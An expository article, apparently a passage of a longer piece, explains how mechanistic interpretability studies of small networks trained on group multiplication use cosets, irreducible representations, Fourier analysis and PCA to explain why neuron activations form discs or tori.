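# The low-dimensional geometry of neuron activations in networks trained on group operations

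## Groups, cosets and the networks trained to multiply

A group operation is a rule that combines two elements of a set into a third, as addition combines two numbers. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small neural networks to carry out such operations and then examined the trained networks to find out how they do it. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's algorithm from the numbers inside it. Much of the evidence is geometric. When researchers feed a network every possible pair of inputs and record the values of a set of related neurons (the network's basic computing units), those values usually lie close to a simple shape in a few dimensions. Researchers plot this shape and use it to argue which algorithm the network runs.

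Researchers use these tasks because the right answer is known exactly. A network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run all of them, and group theory supplies precise candidates for what the network might have learned. Anyone can then check an interpretation's predictions number by number. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) relied on this in *A Toy Model of Universality* to compare what their networks had learned with a known ground truth. This doesn't guarantee agreement, since Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the networks had learned a different algorithm.

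### Groups

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set and meets three conditions. The operation is associative, so (a·b)·c = a·(b·c). The set has an identity element e, such that e·a = a·e = a for every element a. Every element a has an inverse a⁻¹, such that a·a⁻¹ = e. The order of a group is the number of elements in it.

Nearly all the work in this area uses three families of groups. The cyclic group Cₙ is the numbers 0 to n−1 under addition modulo n, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. In C₆, for example, 4 + 5 = 3. The dihedral group Dₙ consists of the symmetries of a regular polygon with n sides. D₃, the symmetries of the triangle, has six elements: the identity e, the rotations r and r² by 120 and 240 degrees, and three reflections s, rs and r²s. The symmetric group Sₙ consists of all the ways to reorder n objects,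 so S₅ has 5·4·3·2·1 = 120 elements.

Cyclic groups are commutative, meaning that a + b = b + a. The other two families are not commutative when n is at least 3. In D₃, for example, sr equals r²s, which is a different reflection from rs, so rotating and then reflecting a triangle gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating it.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) points out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same group with different names for its elements. A network that receives each element as a bare symbol cannot distinguish the two operations.

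### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. In C₆, the set {0,3} is a subgroup because 3 + 3 = 0, so sums of its members stay in the set. Adding 1 to both members gives {1,4}, adding 2 gives {2,5}, and adding 3 gives {0,3} again. These three sets are the cosets of {0,3}. They are the same size, don't overlap, and together contain every element of the group. Two numbers are in the same coset exactly when they have the same remainder modulo 3.

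A cyclic group of order n has exactly one subgroup for each divisor of n. When n is prime, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, and neither is useful for sorting elements into classes. Many of the experiments use a prime n, such as 59 or 113. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) therefore use a looser notion, the approximate coset, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

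If a group is not commutative, the left and right cosets of a subgroup H can differ. The left coset gH contains the products gh for every h in H, and the right coset Hg contains the products hg. For H = {e, s} in D₃, the left coset rH is {r, rs}, but the right coset Hr is {r, sr} = {r, r²s}. The difference is easier to picture with permutations. Stander and colleagues use the subgroup of S₄ made up of the six permutations that leave object 4 in the fourth place. A left coset of this subgroup contains all permutations that put object 4 in a given place, while a right coset contains all permutations that put a given object in the fourth place.

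A subgroup H is normal when its left and right cosets coincide, so that gH = Hg for every g in the group. Every subgroup of a commutative group is normal. In D₃, the subgroup of rotations {e, r, r²} is normal, but the subgroup {e, s} is not.

Whether a subgroup H is normal affects what a network can compute. If H is normal, the cosets of a and b determine the coset of their product. In C₆, any member of {1,4} plus any member of {2,5} is in {0,3}; in D₃, a reflection times a reflection is always a rotation. Zhang and Li (2026) stress in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* that this fails for other subgroups. For example, take H = {e, s} in D₃, so that Hr = {r, r²s}. Then r·r = r² and r·r²s = s, but r² and s belong to different right cosets of H. One can still update a right coset Hq if one knows the next factor x itself, not just its coset, because (Hq)x = H(qx).

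Apart from the trivial subgroup and the whole group, the only normal subgroup of S₅ is A₅, the 60 permutations made from an even number of swaps. A network trained on S₅ could therefore work out whether the product is even or odd from whether each factor is even or odd. To get any further with cosets, it needs a more sophisticated method.

The training data contains none of this vocabulary, and whether a network learns anything corresponding to it is an empirical question. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the hidden activations of trained networks. For some subgroups, the classifiers reliably identified the input pairs that lay inside the subgroup. The researchers looked just as hard for evidence that the networks treated the identity element as special and found none.

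### Irreducible representations

A representation ρ assigns each group element an invertible matrix so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying matrices: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). For C₆, one representation sends x to the rotation of the plane by 60x degrees. Another sends x to the rotation by 120x degrees. The second gives the same matrix to 0 and 3, to 1 and 4, and to 2 and 5, so it is constant on the cosets of {0,3}. This is the simplest link between representations and cosets, the two concepts this literature uses to describe trained networks.

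An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that no change of coordinates can split into smaller independent blocks. For the cyclic group Cₙ, with real numbers as entries, the irreps that matter are the plane rotations

ρ(x) = [ cos(2πfx/n), −sin(2πfx/n) ; sin(2πfx/n), cos(2πfx/n) ],

one for each whole number f between 0 and n/2. The number f is the frequency. Frequencies f and n−f describe the same irrep, once turning clockwise and once anticlockwise, so C₅₉ has 29 of them, plus the trivial irrep that sends everything to 1.

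Permutation matrices give an example of a representation that does split. Each element of S₅ can be written as the 5×5 matrix that shuffles the five coordinates. Every such matrix fixes the vector (1,1,1,1,1), so that direction forms a block of its own. The remaining four-dimensional block is the standard irrep. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe it geometrically. The five coordinate axes become five evenly spaced vectors on a sphere in four dimensions, and each permutation shuffles those vectors. S₅ also has a one-dimensional sign irrep, which sends even permutations to +1 and odd ones to −1, so it records only which coset of A₅ a permutation belongs to.

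Over the complex numbers, the squares of the dimensions of a group's irreps add up to the order of the group. For D₃, the sum is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For S₅, the dimensions are 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and their squares sum to 120. The list of candidate irreps is short enough for an analyst to go through all of it.

### The task and the networks

The multiplication table of a group with n elements has n² entries. Given a pair (a,b), the network must name the product. The experimenter trains it on some of the entries and tests it on the rest. Power and colleagues compare this to filling in a Sudoku. Chughtai and colleagues train their S₅ networks on 40% of the table. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 30% for addition modulo 113, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20%, or 1,882 of 9,409 pairs, for addition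 modulo 97.

Each element enters as a one-hot vector, a list of n numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In most of the networks, an embedding then replaces that vector with a learned list of numbers, often 128 or 256 of them. Each neuron in the hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its preactivation, and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then uses another set of learned weights to sum the activations into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the network's answer is the one with the largest logit.

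In the simplest version nothing nonlinear happens before the ReLU, so embedding and first-layer weights collapse into a lookup table. Wu and colleagues write the whole network in one line. Leaving aside a constant for each answer, the logit for answer c is

Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU[ lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b) ],

where the sum runs over the neurons. A neuron is then nothing more than three functions on the group: lᵢ for the left input, rᵢ for the right input and uᵢ for the output. For S₅ that comes to 360 numbers per neuron.

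The network needs a nonlinearity to compute the group product. If the logits for addition modulo 2 were plain sums of a term for a and a term for b, the logit for 0 minus the logit for 1 would have the form p(a) + q(b). This difference has to be positive for (0,0) and (1,1) and negative for (0,1) and (1,0). But its values on the first two pairs add up to p(0) + p(1) + q(0) + q(1), and so do its values on the other two, so they can't have opposite signs. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the sum, because ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is 0 when the inputs agree and 1 when they differ. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove a related result for every finite group: under mild conditions on the encoding, no linear map takes the encoded inputs to the encoded product.

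Networks differ most in how they bring the two inputs together, and the shape of the activations depends on it. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compare four designs on addition modulo 59, all with one embedding table shared by both inputs:

- **Adding.** The network sums the two embeddings and passes the result to the hidden layer. Each neuron is then forced to apply the same function to a as to b.
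- **Concatenating.** The network lays the embeddings end to end, 128 numbers and then another 128. A neuron has separate weights for each half, so its functions of a and of b can differ.
- **Uniform attention.** Attention is the part of a transformer, the architecture behind language models, that mixes information between positions in a sequence. Here the mixing weights are fixed and equal, which comes close to adding.
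- **Learnable attention.** The mixing weights depend on the inputs, as in an ordinary transformer, so the network can already combine a and b in a nonlinear way before the hidden layer.

In their experiments concatenation gave a torus and the other three designs a disc.

A network that only adds embeddings from a shared table can't multiply correctly in a non-commutative group. Its hidden layer receives the same input for (a,b) and (b,a), so it can't give different answers for ab and ba. Chughtai and colleagues therefore trained separate left and right embeddings for S₅, each with 256 numbers, then concatenated them and fed them to 128 ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues used a transformer with four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons, which takes the three symbols "a b =" as input and produces its answer at the last one.

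These tasks first drew attention because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later generalises to the rest. On division modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw near-perfect training accuracy within a thousand steps, but comparable accuracy on the hidden half of the table took almost a million. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) later traced the delay in modular addition to an early phase of training. During this phase, a network can't generalise unless it has seen a constant fraction of all pairs, and it leaves the phase only after it has overfitted.

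### Fourier transforms on a group

Since a neuron in the simple network is a set of functions on the group, one needs a good way to describe such functions. For a cyclic group this is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, which writes any function on the numbers 0 to n−1 as a sum of cosines and sines with whole-number frequencies. Many other sets of building blocks would also do. What recommends the waves is how they behave when one shifts the input:

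cos(2πf(x+s)/n) = cos(2πfs/n)·cos(2πfx/n) − sin(2πfs/n)·sin(2πfx/n).

Adding b to a shifts a wave by b. The shifted wave is a mixture of the cosine and sine at the same frequency, so the operation the network has to learn never mixes one frequency with another.

On a general group, the irreps play the role of the frequencies. The transform of a function h at the irrep ρ is the sum of h(g)·ρ(g)† over all elements g, where † stands for the conjugate transpose. This sum is a small matrix instead of a single coefficient, and multiplying every input by a fixed element changes the matrix without mixing it with those of other irreps. The squared size of the function divides exactly among the irreps, as Marchetti and colleagues set out, so a neuron can be described as, for instance, 95% standard irrep.

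Trained networks use only a few of the available frequencies. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of their embedding table for addition modulo 113 and found appreciable weight at only six of the 56 frequencies, of which the later layers used five. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some theoretical support, proving for any finite group that, from almost every random start, each neuron settles on a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate). The proof assumes an idealised form of training on the complete table, with squaring in place of ReLU. The networks in most experiments meet neither condition, so the pattern still has to be measured in them.

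### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is used to plot the recorded values. It starts from a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. With 100 neurons, every input is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and PCA shows whether the points spread out in all 100 dimensions or mostly in a few.

One first centres the matrix by subtracting each column's average from that column, which centres the cloud of points on the origin. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred points vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The components are the eigenvectors of the columns' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along component j. The share of variance that component j explains is λⱼ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. If two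 components together explain 99% of the variance, a two-dimensional plot along them loses only 1%.

Suppose 100 neurons each compute A·cos(2πfx/59 + φ) from a single input x, with the same frequency f but their own amplitude A and phase φ. The angle-addition formula lets us write each neuron's activation as a weighted sum of cos(2πfx/59) and sin(2πfx/59). PCA therefore finds at most two components with nonzero variance, however many neurons there are. The activations for the 59 inputs lie on a circle or an ellipse unless all the phases are equal or differ by multiples of π. PCA needs two components for a circle, even though a circle is a one-dimensional curve, because it measures the dimension of the flat space containing the points.

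The orientation of such a picture has no meaning. When two eigenvalues are equal, as they are for a perfect circle, any rotation of the two axes is equally valid, so two runs of the same analysis may show the same circle at different angles.

Earlier plots of these networks used t-SNE, a method that is designed to keep neighbouring points together, distorts the space to do so, and depends on a random start. Power and colleagues used it to plot the output weights of a network trained on S₅ and found clusters, each a coset of a small subgroup. When Chughtai and colleagues tried to reproduce this, their t-SNE plots of the embeddings also showed cosets, but of a different subgroup, which changed from run to run. Because t-SNE is random, they couldn't tell whether this was meaningful. PCA of their output weights gave two clusters, one of even permutations and one of odd permutations.

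## Building the matrix: which activations and which neurons

PCA can be applied to several different matrices from a trained network, so an analyst first decides which activations to record and then which neurons to include. Both choices affect the geometry that PCA shows. For example, the same two neurons can give three points on a line, a triangle or just two points, depending on where in the network one reads them.

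### Four matrices to choose from

The smallest candidate is the embedding matrix, which has one row for each of the n group elements. Its columns are the learned embedding coordinates or, once the embedding and first-layer weights are combined into a lookup table, the neurons' functions lᵢ or rᵢ. In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed, each embedding matrix had rank 17 out of a possible 120. The standard irrep accounted for 16 dimensions and 93.0% of the variance, and the sign irrep for one dimension and 6.95%. Each row describes one element, so the matrix shows what the network stores about single elements but not how it combines two.

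The preactivation matrix has a row for every input pair (a,b) and a column for every neuron. That makes 3,481 rows for C₅₉ and 14,400 for S₅. If nothing nonlinear happens before the hidden layer, each entry is lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b), so the matrix holds no more information than the two lookup tables. It arranges their sums by input pair, and the ReLU acts on these sums. Networks with learnable attention can depart from this additive form. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few first-layer neurons in those networks whose preactivations included a wave in a+b as well as the usual separate waves in a and b.

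The activation matrix has the same size but records values after the ReLU. In a network without attention, these are the first values that can depend on the product ab, but the part that does may be small. For the neurons that Chughtai and colleagues assigned to the standard irrep, functions of a alone explained 39.6% of the variance, functions of b alone 37.1%, and functions of the product 11.3%. When they removed the parts that depended on a or b alone, the loss didn't change. The leading components of an activation matrix can therefore be mostly variation that doesn't affect the answer.

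The last candidate takes the outgoing weights into account. The output contribution of a set S of neurons to answer c is

C_S(a,b; c) = Σ_{i in S} uᵢ(c) · ReLU[ lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b) ].

The contribution of the neurons in S to the logits is the matrix of their activations multiplied by their outgoing weights. It has n² rows, one for each input pair, and n columns, one for each possible answer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues study this contribution separately for each frequency. They also plot the unweighted sum of a neuron cluster's activations, which the network never computes, as a heatmap to summarize where the neurons are active.

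Output contributions add up exactly. In a network whose last layer is linear, the logit for c is a bias β(c) plus a sum over all hidden neurons. If every neuron belongs to exactly one cluster, with any leftovers in a cluster of their own, one can do that sum cluster by cluster:

logit(a,b; c) = β(c) + Σ_S C_S(a,b; c).

The equation is exact for any grouping of the neurons, even a random one, so its exactness is no evidence that the clusters mean anything. The equation is useful because everything the network does must appear in some cluster's contribution or in the bias. If the network has several hidden layers, the equation applies to the neurons in the last one. A transformer with a connection that bypasses the hidden layer needs one more term for that path. The probabilities don't add up in this way, because softmax isn't linear.

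The outgoing weights alone can make a plot of output contributions flat. In the simple-neuron model of McCracken and colleagues, a neuron of frequency f has outgoing weights proportional to cos(2πf(c − s)/n), where the shift s is the sum of its two input shifts. Each row of the cluster's matrix is then a mixture of cos(2πfc/n) and sin(2πfc/n). The points therefore lie in a plane whatever the neurons do with their inputs, and only the arrangement of the points within that plane is informative.

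### One pair of neurons, four pictures

Wu and colleagues found a circuit for the sign irrep that is small enough to follow through all four matrices. Let s(x) be +1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. One neuron computes ReLU[s(a) − s(b)], the other computes ReLU[s(b) − s(a)], and both have outgoing weight −s(c), up to scale.

| Matrix | Size for S₅ | Where the rows land |
|---|---|---|
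| Lookup table for a | 120 × 2 | (1,−1) for even a, (−1,1) for odd a |
| Preactivations | 14,400 × 2 | (0,0) if a and b have the same parity, otherwise (2,−2) or (−2,2) |
| Activations | 14,400 × 2 | (0,0) if a and b have the same parity, otherwise (2,0) or (0,2) |
| Output contributions | 14,400 × 120 | 0 for every c if a and b have the same parity, otherwise −2s(c) |

The preactivations form three points on a line. Pairs with an even product sit in the middle and pairs with an odd product sit at the two ends, so no single threshold separates even products from odd ones. The ReLU moves the points into a triangle, where a straight line can separate them. The outgoing weights then bring the two odd-product corners together, so only the output contributions form one cluster for even products and one for odd.

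The bias then adds s(c), which turns the contributions 0 and −2s(c) into logits of s(c) and −s(c). PCA does not show this step, because centring a column removes any constant added to it.

In the same circuit, the ReLU spreads variance across three terms, since ReLU[s(a) − s(b)] = ½[1 + s(a) − s(b) − s(a)s(b)]. The terms s(a), s(b) and s(a)s(b) have equal variance, and only the last depends on the product ab. Chughtai and colleagues measured this split in their sign neurons, where a, b and ab each accounted for 33.3% of the variance.

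### Sorting neurons by frequency

Real networks have hundreds of neurons with different jobs, so the analyst has to sort them before plotting. For a cyclic group, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Take one neuron's n² preactivations and arrange them in an n × n grid, with a along one side and b along the other.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform, which writes the grid as a sum of waves. Each wave has one whole-number frequency in the a direction and one in the b direction.
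3. Find the strongest frequency, ignoring the coefficient at (0,0), which is only the grid's average. Frequencies f and n−f count as the same.
4. Place the columns of all neurons with the same strongest frequency side by side. The result, with n² rows and one column per neuron in the cluster, goes into PCA.

A simple neuron, with preactivation cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R), has nonzero Fourier coefficients only at (f,0), (0,f) and their mirror images. The angles of the coefficients at (f,0) and (0,f) are the phases φ_L and φ_R. A wave in a+b would appear at (f,f) instead, so the transform shows both the neuron's frequency and whether the network has combined the inputs before the hidden layer.

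It is safer to sort on preactivations than on activations, because the ReLU creates new frequencies. For a single cosine,

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − …,

so a neuron of frequency 5 also has some weight at frequency 10 once it has passed through the ReLU. In a network that uses both frequencies, the two clusters would overlap.

Step 3 labels every neuron, even one that mixes two frequencies almost equally or holds only noise. To limit this problem, it helps to record the share of each neuron's variance at its strongest frequency and set aside the neurons where that share is low.

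### Sorting neurons by irrep or by coset

For other groups, Wu and colleagues replace frequencies with irreps. They write out the d × d matrix ρ(g) for every element g and read the result as d² lists of numbers, each as long as the group. These lists span a subspace of dimension d², and the subspaces of different irreps are at right angles to each other. If P_ρ denotes projection onto the subspace of ρ, the share of a weight vector w (lᵢ, rᵢ or uᵢ, with its average removed) that lies inside the irrep is

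‖P_ρ w‖² / ‖w‖².

Wu and colleagues assign a neuron to ρ if this share exceeds about 90% for all three vectors. This threshold is demanding compared with what a random vector would give. The largest irrep of S₅ has dimension 6 and so takes up 36 of the 120 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 30% of its variance there and about 13% in the standard irrep.

Stander and colleagues sort by subgroup instead. They ask how much a function f on the group still varies once one looks inside the cosets of a subgroup H:

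C_H(f) = Σ_{gH} Var[ f restricted to gH ] / Var[ f ].

A score of zero means that f is constant on every coset. The score is computed separately for a neuron's left and right functions, and a search finds the subgroup with the lowest score. The search is feasible because S₅ has only 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455.

The score adds the variances within the cosets instead of averaging them, so it can exceed 1. For example, one of their neurons eventually became constant on the cosets of a subgroup of order 20, which has six cosets in S₅. After 100,000 training steps, the neuron's score was 2.96, so the average variance within a coset was still about half of the total variance. After 130,000 steps, the score had fallen below 0.00001.

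Two subgroups also have scores that don't depend on the neuron. The whole group always scores 1, because it has a single coset. The subgroup that contains only the identity always scores 0, because each of its cosets is a single element, so the search has to leave it out. A function that is constant on the cosets of H is also constant on the cosets of every smaller subgroup inside H, so when several subgroups tie, the largest is the informative one.

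Sorting neurons by irrep can produce different clusters from sorting them by coset. S₅ has far more subgroups than irreps, and Stander and colleagues found neurons tied to a subgroup of order 10 that lay in one irrep in some runs and a different one in others. Researchers disagree about which description is closer to the network's algorithm. For building a matrix, irreps have the practical advantage that their subspaces don't overlap, so a neuron with 90% of its variance in one can't also belong to another.

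### How cleanly the neurons sort

In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues sorted the 128 hidden neurons of their main S₅ network and found 119 standard neurons, 7 sign neurons and 2 that never activated, with no mixtures. They got the same clusters from the neurons' inputs as from their outputs. Sorting by outgoing weights worked nearly as well, with 99.9% of the variance in the sign neurons' weights in the sign irrep and 93.4% of the variance in the standard neurons' weights in the standard irrep.

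Stander and colleagues did the same with cosets in 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆. Over 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of these scored below one millionth. A score below 1 is weak evidence, since the whole group already scores 1. The results are somewhat less clean under a stricter threshold, with 24 of the 128 neurons in the median S₅ network scoring 0.00001 or more. Wu and colleagues, who trained another 100 networks on S₅, report that all of them had neurons confined to single irreps and concentrated on cosets. They could fully explain only about half of these networks, so sorting neurons cleanly into clusters doesn't guarantee an understanding of what a cluster computes.

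In attention networks, some first-layer neurons combine separate waves in a and b with a wave in a+b, all at the same frequency. These neurons are still assigned to the right cluster, but they don't fit the formula for a simple neuron, so a shape derived from that formula describes them only approximately.

### What goes wrong when all neurons go into one plot

Running PCA on the whole layer, without first sorting the neurons into clusters, combines every cluster's shape in one matrix. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated across the full set of n² input pairs, so each shape occupies its own dimensions. A cluster whose points form a disc needs two components, so a network with five such clusters needs ten. If the clusters are equally strong, the first two components hold only 20% of the variance.

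Those two components may come from different clusters. If one cluster has eigenvalues 5.1 and 4.9 and another has 5.0 and 4.8, the first component comes from the first cluster and the second component from the second, so the plot shows one coordinate of each disc instead of either whole disc. Equal eigenvalues are worse, because each axis can then mix several frequencies, and a little noise is enough to determine the mixture. Using only some of the input pairs, such as the training set, adds to the problem because the waves are then no longer exactly uncorrelated.

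How serious this is depends on how many frequencies the network has learned. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. With a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, the number drops sharply and grows only like the logarithm of n. They offer a reason for this. If a network picks m frequencies at random and its logits are the sum of the matching cosines, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least p, provided that

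m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 113, p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. The values of p and δ are arbitrary, but the result is close to the five or six frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. At the other extreme, a one-hot network for addition modulo 59 could have 29 clusters. If each cluster needed four dimensions, pooling them would spread the variance over 116 components.

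Pooling can also give a small cluster too much prominence. In the S₅ network of Chughtai and colleagues, the sign irrep accounts for 9.58% of the variance of the output weights, all of it along one direction. The standard irrep accounts for 84.5%, but this is spread over up to 16 directions, averaging about 5% each. This probably explains why their PCA of the output weights separated even permutations from odd ones, even though 119 of the 128 neurons were unrelated to parity.

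### Why a neuron settles on one irrep

The architecture does not restrict a neuron to one irrep. Two proofs from 2026 show that this restriction arises from training. One is a theorem by He and colleagues, and readers can follow its core by hand.

With squaring in place of the ReLU, a neuron's activation is

(l(a) + r(b))² = l(a)² + 2l(a)r(b) + r(b)².

Early in training the logits are close to zero, and the network gives every answer about the same probability. In that regime the loss is approximately linear in the logits. It then splits into a separate term for each neuron, and the neurons train independently of one another. The squares l(a)² and r(b)² don't help any neuron. For a fixed a, the correct answer takes every value once as b varies, so l(a)² favours no answer over another. What training increases is the remaining term,

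Σ_{a,b} l(a) · r(b) · u(ab).

On a cyclic group, where u(ab) means u(a+b), if l, r and u are cosines, this sum is zero unless all three have the same frequency. For example, it is zero for a neuron that responds to a at frequency 3 and to b at frequency 5. The sum therefore splits into one term per frequency, and each term is a product of three amplitudes.

He and colleagues also hold the lengths of l, r and u fixed, so more amplitude at one frequency leaves less for the others. In the simplest case, all three functions have the same amplitude x_f at each frequency f, and their phases match. Up to constants, training then maximises Σ x_f³ while Σ x_f² stays at 1. The sum of cubes is 1 when all the amplitude is at one frequency, 2 · (1/√2)³, or about 0.71, when it is split evenly between two, and 1/√k when it is split evenly among k. Concentrating on one frequency is best because the objective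 is cubic while the constraint is quadratic.

Training also favors a single irrep. The amplitude of l at a given frequency grows in proportion to the product of the amplitudes of r and u at that frequency, so a frequency that starts ahead pulls further ahead. An exact tie is an unstable equilibrium. He and colleagues show that every equilibrium that mixes irreps is either unstable in this way or reachable only from a negligible set of starting points. For commutative groups, they also show that the irrep that dominates at the start almost always remains dominant, while the others shrink exponentially fast. If the group isn't commutative, each function's Fourier coefficient is a matrix, and training reduces that matrix to rank one. Wu and colleagues had already measured this in trained S₅ networks.

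Besides squaring and the complete table, the proof requires a small output scale and continuous training with fixed lengths. The neurons reach a single irrep as training time goes to infinity under the approximate loss, but the approximate and true losses provably stay close only for a limited time.

Marchetti and colleagues start from a different idealisation. All weights begin vanishingly small, the loss is squared error, and the activation is a polynomial, which is quadratic for two inputs. In this regime a neuron stays near zero for a long time while its weights slowly turn towards whatever would reduce the remaining error most. It then grows abruptly. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the best direction always lies within a single irrep and its conjugate. For two inputs, it is the irrep not yet learned that has the largest value of

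‖x̂[ρ]‖³ / √(C_ρ · d_ρ),

where x̂[ρ] is the Fourier coefficient at ρ of the vector that encodes the group elements, ‖·‖ is its largest stretching factor, d_ρ is the dimension of ρ, and C_ρ is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise. Once the network has learned an irrep, that irrep drops out of the error, and the remaining neurons turn to the next. The network thus learns irreps one at a time.

This argument relies on an unproved assumption that neurons stay within their irrep while they grow, although the researchers observe this in experiments. It also requires different irreps to have distinct scores. One-hot inputs violate this condition because ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is then 1 for every irrep, so all irreps of the same type and dimension have the same score.

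The two theories agree that neurons specialise but differ on which irreps predominate. With one-hot inputs, the formula of Marchetti et al. favours low-dimensional irreps. For S₅, it gives 1 for the sign irrep, 0.5 for the standard irrep and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. He et al. found the opposite tendency in experiments on S₄, with more neurons specialising in higher-dimensional irreps. Their explanation is that a larger irrep usually holds more of a neuron's weight at a random start, and this initial advantage outweighs the better score that a smaller irrep could eventually reach.

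The networks of Chughtai and colleagues fit the first account better, though not perfectly. Over 50 runs on S₅, they learned the sign irrep early and consistently, and they never learned the six-dimensional irrep. But they learned the standard irrep much more often than its product with the sign irrep, which also has dimension 4 and so the same score. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of neurons each irrep needs. They say a complete circuit takes at least 25 neurons for the standard irrep and at least 100 for the product, in a hidden layer that has only 128.

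## Cyclic groups: why PCA shows a disc or a torus

For addition modulo n, the neurons in one cluster share a frequency and differ mainly in their phases, so the shape of the PCA plot is predictable. If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, the preactivations fill a flat disc. If the two phases vary independently, the preactivations lie on a torus that spans four dimensions. Both results follow from the angle-addition formula, and the same algebra shows how the ReLU and the outgoing weights affect each shape.

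### From one neuron to a matrix

Let θx = 2πfx/n be the angle that frequency f gives to the number x. In this notation, the preactivation of a simple neuron is

cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR),

with one phase for each input.

Trained first-layer neurons come close to this formula. McCracken and colleagues fitted it to networks trained on addition modulo 59, with between 512 and about 16,000 hidden neurons. The fit improved with width as traces of other frequencies faded. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer with uniform attention and 512 hidden neurons, trained on the same task. In most of its neurons, a single frequency explained more than 96% of the preactivation variance. *Assign and Add* (2026) adds only weak evidence, since it reports a near-perfect match for just one neuron, of frequency 11, in a model trained on a different arithmetic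 task.

As with a wave in a single input, the angle-addition formula separates the phases from the inputs:

cosφL·cosθa − sinφL·sinθa + cosφR·cosθb − sinφR·sinθb.

The preactivation matrix X is therefore a product VW. Each row of V holds cosθa, sinθa, cosθb and sinθb for one input pair, and each column of W holds one neuron's weights on these four values, which are determined by its phases. Since V has four columns, the rank of X, which is the number of independent directions its rows span, is at most four.

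If φL and φR are the same angle φ in every neuron, the terms combine further:

(cosθa + cosθb)·cosφ − (sinθa + sinθb)·sinφ.

Now only two functions of the input remain, and X has rank 2.

The points (cosθa, sinθa) and (cosθb, sinθb) each lie on a unit circle, and a torus is the set of all pairs of points from two circles. It is usually drawn as the surface of a doughnut, but in four dimensions it fits without distortion. The n² input pairs form a regular grid on it. With equal phases, the network keeps only the sum of the two points. Two points on a unit circle can add up to any point within distance 2 of the origin, so the sums fill a disc.

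This also explains why the network's design affects whether PCA shows a disc or a torus. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular embeddings as a consistent finding across studies of modular addition. A network that adds two of these embeddings produces the disc, while one that concatenates them can keep the whole torus.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state the result as Theorem 4.1. They treat the phases as random variables because the phases depend on a random start and random training steps. The theorem assumes simple neurons, n of at least 3 and a cluster of at least two neurons. It also assumes that each neuron's left and right phases have the same probability distribution, which is plausible because a + b = b + a. The possible phase pairs must also cover a set of positive measure, so they aren't confined to a few special values. Under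 these conditions, with probability 1, X has the rank-2 form if the two phases are always equal and the rank-4 form otherwise.

The factorisations hold for any phases. The assumptions only rule out coincidences that would lower the rank. For example, if a single phase applied to both inputs of every neuron in a cluster, every column of X would be identical and the rank would be 1.

The theorem's rank-4 case needs at least four neurons, not two, because a matrix's rank can't exceed its number of columns. Unequal phases also aren't enough for a torus. If every neuron's right phase were its left phase plus 90 degrees, X would still have rank 2, because the offset only shifts b. The positive-measure condition excludes this case, since such phase pairs lie on a line in the square of possible pairs, and a line has no area. Equal phases lie on a line too, so for the disc the condition has to be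 read as referring to length along that line.

Neurons in trained networks also have amplitudes, which the theorem leaves out. If a neuron weights both inputs equally, its amplitude only rescales its column. If every neuron had equal phases for a and b but weighted b half as strongly as a, each point would be the sum of a vector of length 1 and a vector of length ½. The points would then lie between radius ½ and radius 1½, leaving a hole in the middle of the disc.

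The disc is a linear projection of the torus:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄).

The projection discards the differences x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, which carry the order of the inputs, so (a,b) and (b,a) map to the same point. For n = 59, the 3,481 input pairs give 3,481 points on the torus but only 1,770 on the disc. Losing the order is harmless because modular addition doesn't depend on it. The disc also has a weakness that appears only at the output.

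### Why the variances come in equal sets

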